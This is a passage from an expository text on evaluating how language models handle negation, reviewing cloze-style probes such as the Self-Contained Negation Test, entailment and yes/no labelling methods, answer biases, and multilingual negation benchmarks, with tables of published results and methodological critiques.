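Kassner and Schütze also tested how easily an added word changes an answer. They took statements that BERT-large had completed correctly and put a wrong word and a question mark in front. BERT-large had completed "Birds can ____" with "fly", but it completed "Talk? Birds can ____" with "talk", with a probability of about 82%. They chose the wrong word in four ways. The table shows how far accuracy fell from 100% in two groups of facts.

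| Choice of misleading word | Example before "Munich is located in ____" | Fall, many subjects share an answer (7,034 items) | Fall, birthplaces (386 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The right answer to a similar item | Somalia? | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong word that the model already ranked high | Prussia? | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same word, then 20 short neutral sentences | Prussia? "This is great." and so on | 41.2 | 98.4 |

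The random words are a baseline for how much damage any odd opening does, and the rest of the fall comes from the word being a plausible answer. The largest falls may not be pure copying, because the model was already inclined to predict those words, so a small push could be enough. People might also read "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ____" as a question followed by its answer, and say "Kiev". Still, a single word outweighed a stored fact, even from 20 sentences away, whereas in the negated statements a stored fact outweighed the "not". A model can therefore fail because of what it has memorised when the test has no premise, and because of copying when it has one.

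### A negated blank has many right answers

Only a few words fit "A robin is a ____", but almost any noun fits "A robin is not a ____". Kletz and colleagues point out that this puts the negated sentence at a disadvantage when only the top prediction is checked. Suppose a model fills the blank in "Ana was not born in ____", where Lisbon is the forbidden word. It spreads 95% of its probability evenly over 100 other cities, so each gets 0.95%, and Lisbon gets the remaining 5%. Lisbon is then the top prediction, and this counts as a failure in the copy rate, although the model gave almost all its probability to acceptable words. A tester should record the probability of the forbidden word along with the top prediction.

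Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object to "Birds cannot fly" on different grounds. A language model predicts what people write, and people do write that sentence about ostriches, in multiple-choice exams, and in jokes ("Barcelona cannot win the Champions League!" "Oh yes, and birds cannot fly."). They have little reason to write that birds cannot breastfeed, although it's true. A person who reads "Birds cannot fly" without context imagines something like a biology lesson and judges it false. The model has no such setting, so "fly" may be a reasonable prediction of the next word.

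People often don't fill such blanks with the expected word. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) asked two people to complete 100 sentences from each of two new sets of "A robin is (not) a ____" items. Their answers matched the expected word 58.5% of the time on a set built from templates and 45.5% on a set written by GPT-3. The best model reached about 40% on both. A model that scores 50% on a test like this may therefore do as well as a person.

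The same study shows what a tiny test can do to a conclusion. The original items came from a psychology experiment and amounted to 18 pairs. Shivagunde and colleagues counted how often the top prediction changed when they added "not". BERT-base changed its answer on 16.7% of the original pairs, which is three of them, but on 53.5% of 770 new template pairs and 35.9% of 750 pairs from GPT-3. They also estimated the statistical power of each set, meaning the chance that it would reveal a real difference between the two best models. It was 0.01 for the 18 pairs and 1.00 for the GPT-3 set. (For the template set it was still only 0.04, so size alone doesn't guarantee it.)

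Counting changed predictions can also mislead, because a model can change from a right answer to a silly one. T5-large, another model in the study, changed its prediction on 44% of the template pairs and on none of the GPT-3 pairs. That difference seems to reflect formatting more than how the model handles negation.

One way round the many-answers problem is to list the words that would be wrong and ignore everything else. Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, did this for 3,360 negated statements, taking the wrong words from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge. They left out kinds of statement where the affirmative and the negated version can both be true, such as "Some adults are immature". Their score is the share of a model's top *k* predictions that appear on the wrong list:

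HR@*k* = (number of the top *k* predictions on the wrong list) / *k*.

Lower is better. With *k* = 1, BERT-base scored 9.6% and BERT-large 13.3%. The larger version also did worse for RoBERTa (15.7% for large, 11.5% for base) and ALBERT (9.2% for large, 4.2% for base). These rates are far below the overlaps in the table above, partly because Jang and colleagues used relations that are easier to negate and partly because errors missing from their list of wrong words aren't counted. BERT-large's score fell from 13.3% at *k* = 1 to 6.0% at *k* = 5, which Jang and colleagues take to mean that the wrong words are at the top of the ranking. Part of the fall comes from the scoring formula, because an item with one listed wrong word can't score above a fifth at *k* = 5.

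They also asked for opposites, with items such as "happy is the antonym of ____". The models often answered with the word in the question, which can't be its own opposite. BERT-base did so for 41% of antonym items and 38% of synonym items, so asking for an antonym instead of a synonym made almost no difference. ALBERT-large repeated the word in 63% of antonym items and RoBERTa-base in 14%. The models are copying from the text, because no stored fact suggests that "happy" is the opposite of "happy". Only a test that supplies the text can measure this copying.

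Even so, researchers still use the factual statements. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, used them to test whether editing BERT-large's internal representations helped it handle "not", and found a slight improvement. Yoon and colleagues found that many answers from newer models also stay the same when the statement is negated.

### Putting a premise in front

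Gubelmann and Handschuh avoided relying on facts by writing about fictional people. A typical item reads "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ____." Here "draw" is wrong and nearly any other activity will do. In the affirmative version, she tries to draw as often as possible, and "draw" naturally completes "So, she really does like to ____." The copy rate should be low in the negated items and may be high in the affirmative ones.

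The researchers chose the verbs to suit each model. Before writing the item about Jessica, they had the model complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ____". The top candidates for roberta-large were "draw" (21%), "write" (16%) and "travel" (15%), so they used "draw" in the item. This deliberately makes the test hard, because the forbidden word is the one the model ranks first without any premise. They repeated the procedure with the words ranked about 50th, 100th and 200th. With 200 first names, 91 professions and 43 sentence templates, this could give up to 12 million test sentences.

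The best model was a roberta-large further trained on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a negation. It copied the verb in about 8% of the negated items and 52% of the affirmative ones. In negated items, it copied the forbidden verb almost 14% of the time when that verb was its top prediction, and less than 3% of the time when the verb was less likely. For a BERT-large with the same extra training, these rates were almost 40% and about 2%. Copy rates from such a test therefore depend heavily on how the tester picked the words, and an average over easy and hard words can make a model look better than it is.

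They also added distractions between the premise and the blank. "Many people, but not Peter, like to swim" puts the forbidden verb near the name again, yet the improved roberta-large copied it in only 12% of cases at most. Oddly, an unrelated remark about the weather and the day of the week raised the rate to about 30%.

Another variation changed the person, so that one character doesn't like to do something but Cleopatra does like to ____. Repeating the verb is now allowed, and in some wordings ("Unlike Peter, Cleopatra does like to ____") almost required. The RoBERTa models repeated it about 86% of the time, so the low copy rates don't come from the models simply avoiding any verb that has appeared after "not".

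Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that almost all their models are sensitive to negation and that the best one understands it. The original XLNet, another model of the period, had a misleadingly low copy rate because it often filled the blank with a closing bracket or a full stop, without using the premise. They left it out of the main comparison. When measuring copy rates, it helps to also read a sample of what the model wrote when it didn't copy.

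### When more than "not" differs

Kletz and colleagues repeated part of this experiment and found that the affirmative and negated items were not minimal pairs. The premise contains "doesn't like to" in one and "tries to ... as often as possible" in the other. One version has "However" before the blank and the other has "So", which partly reveals the answer. The researchers removed these connecting words, kept one verb per item and varied only the words "really" and "does". The table gives the copy rates.

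| Sentence with the blank | roberta-large, affirmative premise | roberta-large, negated premise | bert-large, affirmative premise | bert-large, negated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to ____ | 44.2% | 27.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| She does like to ____ | 31.8% | 25.1% | 91.8% | 58.3% |
| She really likes to ____ | 94.1% | 25.3% | 99.6% | 73.6% |
| She really does like to ____ | 99.8% | 55.9% | 100% | 96.3% |

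With a negated premise, bert-large copies the forbidden verb in 3% of items when the wording is plain and in 96% when it includes "really does", although those two words have no bearing on what Jessica likes. Testing only one wording would have made the model look either very good or very bad.

Another problem is that an item can show that "not" stopped a model from copying a verb only if the model copies the verb when there is no "not". In the affirmative columns, roberta-large repeated the verb after "She does like to" in only 31.8% of items. In one item where it didn't, Maria is a doctor who tries to "pad" as often as possible, and the model wrote that she does like to "teach". In the negated version it wrote "follow". Gubelmann and Handschuh's method counts that as a success with negation, although the model didn't write "pad" in the affirmative version either.

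### The Self-Contained Negation Test

Kletz and colleagues built their test on that principle. It is self-contained, meaning that the premise includes everything the model needs. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix one frame with a premise and a blank: "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____."
2. Combine 200 first names with 91 professions, which gives 18,200 characters, and pair each with every verb on a list. The list holds verbs that can stand without an object and that the model treats as a single unit (597 for the BERT models, 106 for the RoBERTa models).
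3. Run the affirmative version of every combination. Keep a combination only if the model's top prediction repeats the verb.
4. Choose at random up to 20 of the surviving verbs for each character.
5. Rewrite each surviving item with "not" in the premise, with "not" in the sentence that has the blank, and with "not" in both. Write one more version with "very" in place of "not".
6. Measure the copy rate for each version. It is 100% for the affirmative items by construction, so the fall from 100 shows the effect of the added word.

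Step 3 selects a different set of items for each model. For the item about Jessica, both BERT models filled the blank with "smoke", so the item stayed in their sets. Roberta-base wrote "dance" and roberta-large wrote "chat", so their sets exclude it. Roberta-base repeated the verb in 62% of all combinations, and the other three models did so in about 20%. Three models ended up with about 360,000 items each, and roberta-large with 107,856. The test therefore compares how "not" affects each model's tendency to repeat the verb.

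The same design with Ana's birthplace shows what each version is for.

| Premise | Sentence with the blank | Is "Lisbon" acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in Lisbon. | She was born in ____ | Yes; keep the item only if the model writes it. |
| Ana was not born in Lisbon. | She was born in ____ | No |
| Ana was born in Lisbon. | She was not born in ____ | No |
| Ana was not born in Lisbon. | She was not born in ____ | Yes, though other cities may fit too. |
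| Ana was born in Lisbon. | She was indeed born in ____ | Yes |

The version with two negations detects a model that has only learned to avoid any word near a "not", and the version with an extra harmless word detects one whose predictions shift whenever anything changes. Without these controls, either habit would be mistaken for an understanding of negation.

Here is how many points the copy rate fell from 100 in each version of the test by Kletz and colleagues.

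| Added word | Is repeating the verb acceptable? | bert-base | bert-large | roberta-base | roberta-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the sentence with the blank | No | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "not" in the premise | No | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "not" in both | Yes | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very" in the sentence with the blank | Yes | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

A good model has large numbers in the top two rows and small ones below. Bert-base shows the reverse. "Not" lowered its copy rate by only 3.6 and 1.2 points, while "very", which should make no difference, lowered it by 25.5. Bert-large does better except in the last row. Its copy rate fell by 44.7 points after "not" and by nearly as much, 42.9 points, after "very", which suggests that any extra word in that position lowers the rate.

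Roberta-base passes on the premise and hardly at all on the sentence with the blank, where 27.7 barely exceeds the 23.3 for "very". (In their discussion Kletz and colleagues give 46.7 and 20.7 instead of 66.9 and 27.7, but the verdict is the same.)

Roberta-large is the only model that comes close to passing. Its copy rate fell by 64.7 and 82.8 points where the premise or the negated blank forbids the verb, compared with 26 points for "very". It still writes the forbidden verb in 35% and 17% of items. Kletz and colleagues describe its falls on the controls as small, but the one in the third row is 43.5 points. Some of that fall is reasonable, because a dancer who doesn't like to smoke may be unhappy to do many other things. Some may come from a general tendency not to repeat a word after "not", which would also inflate the top two rows. Subtracting 43.5 from 82.8 leaves about 39 points that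 depend on whether the two sentences agree. This is a rough estimate, but it is a fairer measure of the model's grasp of the premise than 82.8.

The frame has its own weakness. "Jessica likes to smoke" and "she isn't happy to smoke" can both be true of somebody trying to quit, so the verb is unlikely in the blank but not impossible. Kletz and colleagues call it semantically forbidden, which is right only if liking to do something and being happy to do it mean the same thing. Repeating the same expression in both sentences, as with "born in", avoids this problem.

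### Changing the person's name

The test assumes that the model takes "she" to be Jessica. If it doesn't, the premise isn't about the person in the next sentence, and repeating the verb isn't a mistake. Kletz and colleagues checked this by replacing the pronoun with a name, either the same one ("Judith is a diplomat who likes to drink. Judith really likes to ____") or a different one ("Joyce is a designer who likes to smoke. Janet really likes to ____"). They selected items separately for each kind of replacement, again keeping only those where the model repeated the verb in the affirmative version.

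Janet may like to smoke even if Joyce doesn't. A model that distinguishes them should keep copying in the items about Janet, and a model that tracks Judith should stop copying in the items about her. The table shows how many points the copy rate fell from 100 when the names were different but of the same gender.

| Added word | roberta-large, same name | roberta-large, different name | bert-large, same name | bert-large, different name |
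|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the sentence with the blank | 28.9 | 11.7 | 41.1 | 47.9 |
| "not" in the premise | 64.1 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| "not" in both | 14.3 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| An adverb without negation | 17.3 | 9.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 |

The second row is the clearest evidence in the study that a model notices a changed name. Adding "not" to the premise reduced roberta-large's copying by 64.1 points when the next sentence was about the same person, but by only 1.9 points when it was about somebody else. With a second name of the other gender, the fall was 10.8 points. Bert-large reacted the same way whoever the second sentence was about, so its apparent success in the main test did not depend on the name "Jessica". It also reacted about as strongly to an ordinary adverb as to a "not" beside the blank.

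The result for roberta-base is less clear. With a pronoun, its copy rate had fallen by 66.9 points after a negated premise, but with the name repeated it fell by only 12.6. The model may have treated the two mentions of the name as two people, since writers normally use a pronoun the second time, or it may have failed on the negation itself. Kletz and colleagues say that the test can't distinguish between these explanations. The wording may also have affected the result. Their examples for this control have "really likes to" before the blank where the main test has "is happy to", and their repetition of the earlier experiment had shown that "really" strongly encourages copying. That could also explain why roberta-large's drop in the first row was only 28.9 points, down from 64.7. A cleaner control would change only the name.

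Only about 4,400 of roberta-large's items passed the selection with two different names of the same gender, compared with 60,800 with a repeated name. The model rarely predicts that Janet likes what Joyce likes, and the few items where it does may not be typical, so the number of surviving items is worth reporting too.

### Other models and other languages

The test covers four masked models, all from 2018 and 2019, and one English sentence frame with "not" attached to the verb. It does not cover "never", "nobody" or "without". Old masked models still matter to some degree because small models take little compute to run, which is why Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, continue to train them on negation. But if roberta-large passes on this frame, it may not pass on another, since the copy rates changed with the word "really".

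Gullace, Kletz and colleagues (2024) built an Italian counterpart in *The Self-Contained Italian Negation Test (SCIN)*. The Italian BERT and RoBERTa models they tested did not adjust their predictions to negation, even where the completed sentence contradicted itself. So the partial success of the English roberta-large doesn't carry over to the Italian models of the same design.

A model can also score low and still encode "not" internally. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023) trained small classifiers to detect whether a sentence contains "not" from a model's internal representation of one other word in the sentence. Guessing would give 50%. The classifiers reached 74.3% with bert-base, which fails the blank test completely, and 76.6% with roberta-large, which nearly passes it. Both models encoded the negation, but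 it affected the word they predicted for the blank differently.

Left-to-right models, which include nearly all current chat assistants, need a different version of the test. Kletz and colleagues say that theirs would have to be completely rethought for these models. The blank comes last, so a left-to-right model can simply continue the sentence. *Life after BERT* (2022) makes that point about the robin sentences, and Shivagunde and colleagues ran GPT-2 and GPT-3 on theirs by cutting off the last word. But a masked model sees the full stop after the blank and has to supply exactly one word, while a left-to-right model may be starting a longer phrase. After "She is happy to" it could write "be", on the way to "be back at work", and the tester would count that as not copying. Extra wording can also affect the results. GPT-3's accuracy on the affirmative items of the two new negation sets fell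 by eight to ten points when Shivagunde and colleagues put an instruction in front of the sentences.

A workable adaptation is to compare the probability of one fixed answer across versions and leave the top prediction aside. For a left-to-right model, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the text before it, so "Lisbon" can be scored even if the model splits it in two. The effect of the negation is then

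log P("Lisbon" | "Ana was born in Lisbon. She was born in") − log P("Lisbon" | "Ana was not born in Lisbon. She was born in").

A positive value means that "not" made "Lisbon", the city it rules out, less likely. The tester should compare this difference with the differences for a harmless addition such as "indeed" and for a premise about Marta. A model with a positive difference can still fail, because "Lisbon" can become less likely and remain the most likely city. Zhou and colleagues found open models that react to "not" in this way and still give the wrong answer. The tester should report the difference together with the share of items in which "Lisbon" is still more likely than every other city on a fixed list.

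## Ask the model for the label

The word a model writes in a blank is only indirect evidence of whether it judges that one sentence follows from another. A tester can also ask the model for the label directly. The model then has to answer with a word or letter, and models tend to favor certain words and letters regardless of the sentences they are given.

### A label word in the blank

In the blank between the two sentences that Schick and Schütze use, the words "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" can stand for entailment, contradiction and neutral. If *s*(*l*) is the model's score for the word that stands for label *l*, the probability of that label is

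*q*(*l*) = e^*s*(*l*) / Σ e^*s*(*l*′),

where the sum runs over the three label words only. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6%, "No" 0.3% and "Maybe" 0.1%, and spreads the other 99% over words like "and". The formula then reports entailment at 60%, although the model would almost never have written any of the three words. It's worth recording their total probability, here 1%, next to the label.

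Schick and Schütze tried two patterns, one with quotation marks around the sentences and one without, and two sets of words ("Yes", "No", "Maybe" and "Right", "Wrong", "Maybe"). With no training on the task, RoBERTa-large averaged 39.1% on MNLI across the four combinations, and the best reached 43.8%. Guessing gives about a third. After they trained the same model on 1,000 labelled examples with these patterns, it scored 85.3%, so a poor result without training on the task is weak evidence about what the model can learn.

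Anyone who copies their word mapping should check it first. As printed, it assigns "No" and "Wrong" to implication and "Yes" and "Right" to contradiction. This is presumably a mistake, since "Mia likes pie? No, Mia hates pie" is the natural way to express a contradiction. A reversed mapping marks correct answers wrong, so accuracy far below chance is a reason to check the mapping before concluding that the model failed.

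### Letters, True or False, and free replies

Chat models follow instructions, so recent tests usually write the question out. For example, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people's entailment labels vary, uses a multiple-choice prompt that defines the three labels, gives the premise and the hypothesis, and asks for a single letter. The program shuffles the letters and their definitions for every item, so A may stand for entailment in one item and for neutral in the next. Otherwise, a model that tends to pick A would seem good at whichever label A stood for. The prompt doesn't say that a repeated name refers to the same person, and a tester who uses it for pairs like Ana's should add that.

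A True/False completion is shorter. The tester starts the model's reply with "The answer is:" and a program blocks every continuation except "True" and "False". This makes every answer readable but hides what the model would otherwise have written. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on yes/no questions about sentences with "probably", "might" and "must". They had to restrict one small Qwen model this way because up to 96% of its unrestricted replies were neither "Yes" nor "No".

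They let the others reply freely, took the first word as the answer and counted unreadable replies as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 20.2%, but 61.5% of its replies were unreadable. On the rest it was right about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. A tester should report both scores, because neither describes the model well alone.

A free reply lets the model explain its answer, but a script then has to extract the label. Asked whether "Marta was born in Lisbon" follows from the premise about Ana, a model might write "No, the premise is about a different person." This reply correctly treats the pair as neutral, but a script that maps "No" to contradiction will mark it wrong. If the model wrote "No, it was Ana who was born there", a script could not determine the label, because the reply could mean that Marta was born somewhere else or only that the premise doesn't give her birthplace.

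### Two answers can hide a changed name

A model might notice "not" but treat all names as the same. The table shows how such a model would label four hypotheses, given the premise "Ana was born in Lisbon", and how a three-way and a two-way test would mark its answers.

| Hypothesis | True label | The model's answer | Three-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in Lisbon | entailment | entailment | right | right |
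| Ana was not born in Lisbon | contradiction | contradiction | right | right |
| Marta was born in Lisbon | neutral | entailment | wrong | wrong |
| Marta was not born in Lisbon | neutral | contradiction | wrong | right |

The model scores 50% when it chooses from three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral) and 75% when it chooses from two (entailed and not entailed), because "not entailed" is correct for both contradiction and neutral items. With two labels, it scores 100% if names are changed only in negated hypotheses. It also scores 100% if the tester removes the neutral items.

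*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on pairs of mathematical sentences. Most of them did very well on entailment and contradiction but struggled with neutral pairs. Llama-3 labelled 48% of the neutral pairs correctly and called 35% of them contradictions. Two-way scoring, which merges neutral and contradiction, would count those 35% as correct and raise its accuracy on neutral pairs to 83%.

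A model can use a third answer to avoid deciding. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 204 logic problems, written as formulas, with the answers True, False and Unknown. The prompt told the models to answer Unknown only if the premises left both True and False possible. GPT-5.2 still answered Unknown to 41.5% of the problems that had a definite answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 72.6%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably raised both rates.

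To reduce these evasions, they also asked about the negation of each hypothesis, which swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged. When a model answered True or False to one and Unknown to the other, they asked it to reconsider the Unknown. If it still answered Unknown, they inferred that label from the other answer. If both answers stayed Unknown, they asked a plain yes/no question about each. The method took four to five calls per problem on average. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude. However, Claude answered True or False on 21 of the 69 problems whose correct label was Unknown, up from 13.

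The same check is useful on sentence pairs where "not" denies the whole hypothesis, but a model that always answers "neutral" will always pass it, so the check can't replace accuracy.

### A preference for one answer

On the negated items alone, a preference for "False" looks like an understanding of negation. Models do favour some answers over others, and the preference depends on the wording of the options. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to four models in two formats. One asked for "Yes" or "No", and the other offered two statements labelled A and B. For each format they took the accuracy on questions whose answer is no, minus the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes, and called the difference Δ. Their bias score is half the gap between the formats:

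(Δ for yes/no − Δ for A/B) / 2.

Δ was consistently larger for yes/no, so the models favoured the word "No" more than the negative statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports the same for English, where replacing an A/B question with a yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The wording also mattered in German and Polish, but with no clear pattern. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more negative judgements when models had to choose between two answers than when they answered on a continuous scale.

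Song and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when a model lacked the knowledge to answer. Giving the model a relevant text generally reduced the bias, which is mildly reassuring for entailment tests, where the premise supplies all the information needed. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase the bias.

The preference isn't always for "No". Hasan and colleagues measured it as the accuracy on items whose answer is "Yes" minus the accuracy on items whose answer is "No". They also reported the lower of the two accuracies as the "competence floor", which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. When the question was plain, the smallest Qwen 3 model accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 54.8% and its floor was 0.095.

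Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the highest at 0.675, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.642. These figures come from direct answers, because Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The wording of the negated questions also lowered some of the floors.

A tester can partly correct for such a preference by measuring it. Hasan and colleagues describe earlier work that gave the model an input with no content, recorded the probability of each label word, and divided the probabilities on real items by these values. If a model gives "False" a probability of 0.8 on the empty input and 0.8 again on a sentence pair, the quotient is 1, and the tester has learned nothing about the model's verdict on that pair.

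### "Yes" to a negated question

When asking about Ana, the tester can put "not" in the hypothesis ("Is it true that Ana was not born in Lisbon?") or in the question ("Is it not true that Ana was born in Lisbon?"). The first version has a clear answer. A "yes" to the second could mean "Yes, it is not true" or "Yes, she was born there", and people use it both ways.

Hasan and colleagues saw this in their benchmark, which negates the question itself. A typical item says that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is correct that he will probably be there. The negated version asks whether this is *incorrect* or *not correct*, which are logically equivalent. Across the 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% on questions with a negative adjective ("incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Accuracy was lowest, at 29.2%, on questions that began "Does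 it not follow that".

Their explanation is that "Is it not correct that …?" can sound like a request for agreement, which confuses the models. But the results of the stronger models suggest that these models consistently read the question as a request for agreement, and answered it about as well as the unambiguous question with the negative adjective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the adjective and 17.5% with "not". Because these are yes/no items and the model almost always gave a readable answer, reversing the answer key for the "not" questions would raise its score to about 82.5%. The same change would raise Claude Opus 4.7's score from 20.8% to about 79%, compared with 78.1% with the adjective.

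Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured the ambiguity by asking eight current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for moral judgements of up to 105 short stories in six languages. For replies that had to begin with "yes" or "no", they used a fixed rule to interpret the opening word and another model to interpret the whole sentence. The two interpretations disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. Stronger judges rechecked a sample of the conflicts after negative questions and upheld the reading of the sentence in 93–96% of them.

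No single rule for interpreting "yes" would fix this. After questions like "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", the English replies followed the rule that "yes" means "I agree" only 22% of the time. After "Don't you think …?" they followed it 99% of the time. The rule also varied by model and by language. These were opinion questions with no true label, but entailment questions should have the same problem, because it comes from how the opening word relates to the rest of the reply.

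Huang, Lu and Cai recommend reading the whole sentence, or making each letter stand for a complete statement ("A: Ana was born in Lisbon. B: Ana was not born in Lisbon.") and varying which statement comes first. The simplest precaution for an entailment test is to keep the question plain and put every "not" in the premise or the hypothesis.

### NoFEVER-ML and NoSNLI-ML

Vrabcova et al. applied this advice on a large scale in their multilingual pairs. *Negation* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, describes how they made the pairs. They started from SNLI and FEVER-NLI, a set of factual claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. They removed the neutral pairs because negation doesn't change those labels consistently. A program then added "not" to the main verb of each remaining hypothesis or removed it, and the team checked every result by hand.

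Each item is a triplet of a premise, a hypothesis and the negated hypothesis. In one triplet, the premise is that *Quay* opened at a cinema in New York, and the hypotheses are "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA". There are 2,600 triplets from FEVER and 6,261 from SNLI. All of them were machine-translated from English into Czech, German and Ukrainian, and samples were checked. The errors found were mostly unrelated to negation. For example, one Ukrainian translation kept the negation but changed "pb and j" to ice cream with soy beans.

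The experiment used nine open models from three families, all trained to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to treat the premise as correct and judge the hypothesis, and the model completed "The answer is:" with True or False. The table shows how much lower accuracy was on hypotheses with negation than on those without it, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Parameters | Loss on FEVER items | Loss on SNLI items |
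|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Mistral Small | 22 billion | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 1.9% | 10.4% |

Vrabcová and colleagues call these numbers both an accuracy difference and a relative change, so a loss of 10% could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the original accuracy. Either way, they conclude that larger models handle negation better. Averaged over all the data, the rank correlation between model size and robustness was 0.867.

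The FEVER column supports the conclusion well, but the SNLI column supports it much less. Apart from the smallest Qwen model, SNLI losses range from 8.0% to 18.8% with no clear trend, and the Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost less than the Mistral model with 123 billion.

A preference for answering "True", rather than a failure to handle negation, could explain part of the smaller models' losses on FEVER, but very little of their losses on SNLI. In the FEVER set, 1,513 of the 2,600 premises entail the plain hypothesis and 1,087 entail the negated one. A model that always answers "True" would therefore score 58.2% on the plain hypotheses and 41.8% on the negated ones, a loss of 16.4 points. The same model would lose only 3.7 points on the SNLI set.

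The losses on SNLI more likely have to do with its labels. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event, so if the premise is about a boat that sank in the Pacific, "A boat did not sink in the Atlantic" would get the label True. A careful reader might object that another boat could have sunk there, and a model that answered "False" for that reason would be marked wrong. Vrabcová and colleagues similarly suggest that FEVER premises state their facts explicitly while SNLI relies on implicit patterns. They also suspect that the Qwen models saw the original SNLI test data in training, because these models did unusually well only on the English SNLI hypotheses without negation. That would make the models' losses on English SNLI look larger.

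A stricter measure is the share of triplets in which a model gave opposite answers to the two hypotheses. On the English FEVER items, it ranged from 64.8% for the smallest Qwen to 94.8% for the largest Llama. It still includes triplets in which both answers are wrong, since those answers are also opposite. Language made less difference than the source of the sentences. For the three largest models, the average loss on the FEVER items was between 1.8% and 2.9% in all four languages. On the SNLI items, it was 13.6% in Czech and 10–11% in the other languages.

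Because the neutral pairs were removed, none of these results show whether a model notices changed names. A model that responds to "not" but ignores names could score perfectly on both sets.

### Why an earlier study found that size did not help

Truong and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion in 2023. The GPT-Neo and OPT models they tested, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, mostly scored below chance on entailment pairs with negation, and the larger ones did no better. The table adds the bigger models that they tested with the question "True, False, or Neither?". Hossain and colleagues wrote the negated pairs in SNLI-neg and MNLI-neg, which have three possible answers. Geiger and colleagues created MoNLI, in which "not" reverses the direction of entailment and there are two possible answers.

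| Model | Parameters | SNLI-neg | MNLI-neg | MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 31.6% | 27.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 26.7% | 35.9% | 54.0% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 64.0% | 54.8% | 47.0% |
| InstructGPT, with a hint about negation | 175 billion | 67.3% | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, with the same hint | 11 billion | 47.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-3 has almost 30 times as many parameters as GPT-J but did no better on SNLI-neg. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored more than twice as high as GPT-3 on the same test. Truong and colleagues concluded that this kind of training matters much more than size. They added that nobody outside OpenAI knew what InstructGPT had trained on, so it may have already seen similar questions.

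The two studies conflict less than it seems. Truong and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had no instruction training and may not have treated the prompt as a request for a label. Vrabcová and colleagues tested nine models, all with instruction training, and the larger ones did better on the FEVER items. Truong and colleagues also found in a small trial that ChatGPT did well on hard items, and warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

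The hint was one sentence saying that the question required reasoning about negation. It raised InstructGPT's score on the negated SNLI and MNLI pairs but lowered it on MoNLI from 47% to 40%, so a result for one wording may not hold for another. A hint that mentions the difficulty also reveals what is being tested.

### True negation against near misses

An entailment label shows whether two sentences can be true together, but not whether one is the exact denial of the other. "Ana was born in Porto" and "Ana was not born in Lisbon" both contradict "Ana was born in Lisbon", but only the second denies it and nothing more. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests this distinction by asking the model to pick a sentence's negation from four options. For "Ana was born in Lisbon and studied in Porto", the options would look like this.

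| Option | Example | Why it is right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True negation | Ana was not born in Lisbon or did not study in Porto | It is true exactly when the original is false. |
| Local negation | Ana was born in Lisbon and did not study in Porto | It denies only one half. |
| Contradiction | Ana was born in Faro and studied in Porto | It conflicts with the original but is not its denial. |
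| Paraphrase | Ana, a native of Lisbon, did her studies in Porto | It means the same as the original. |

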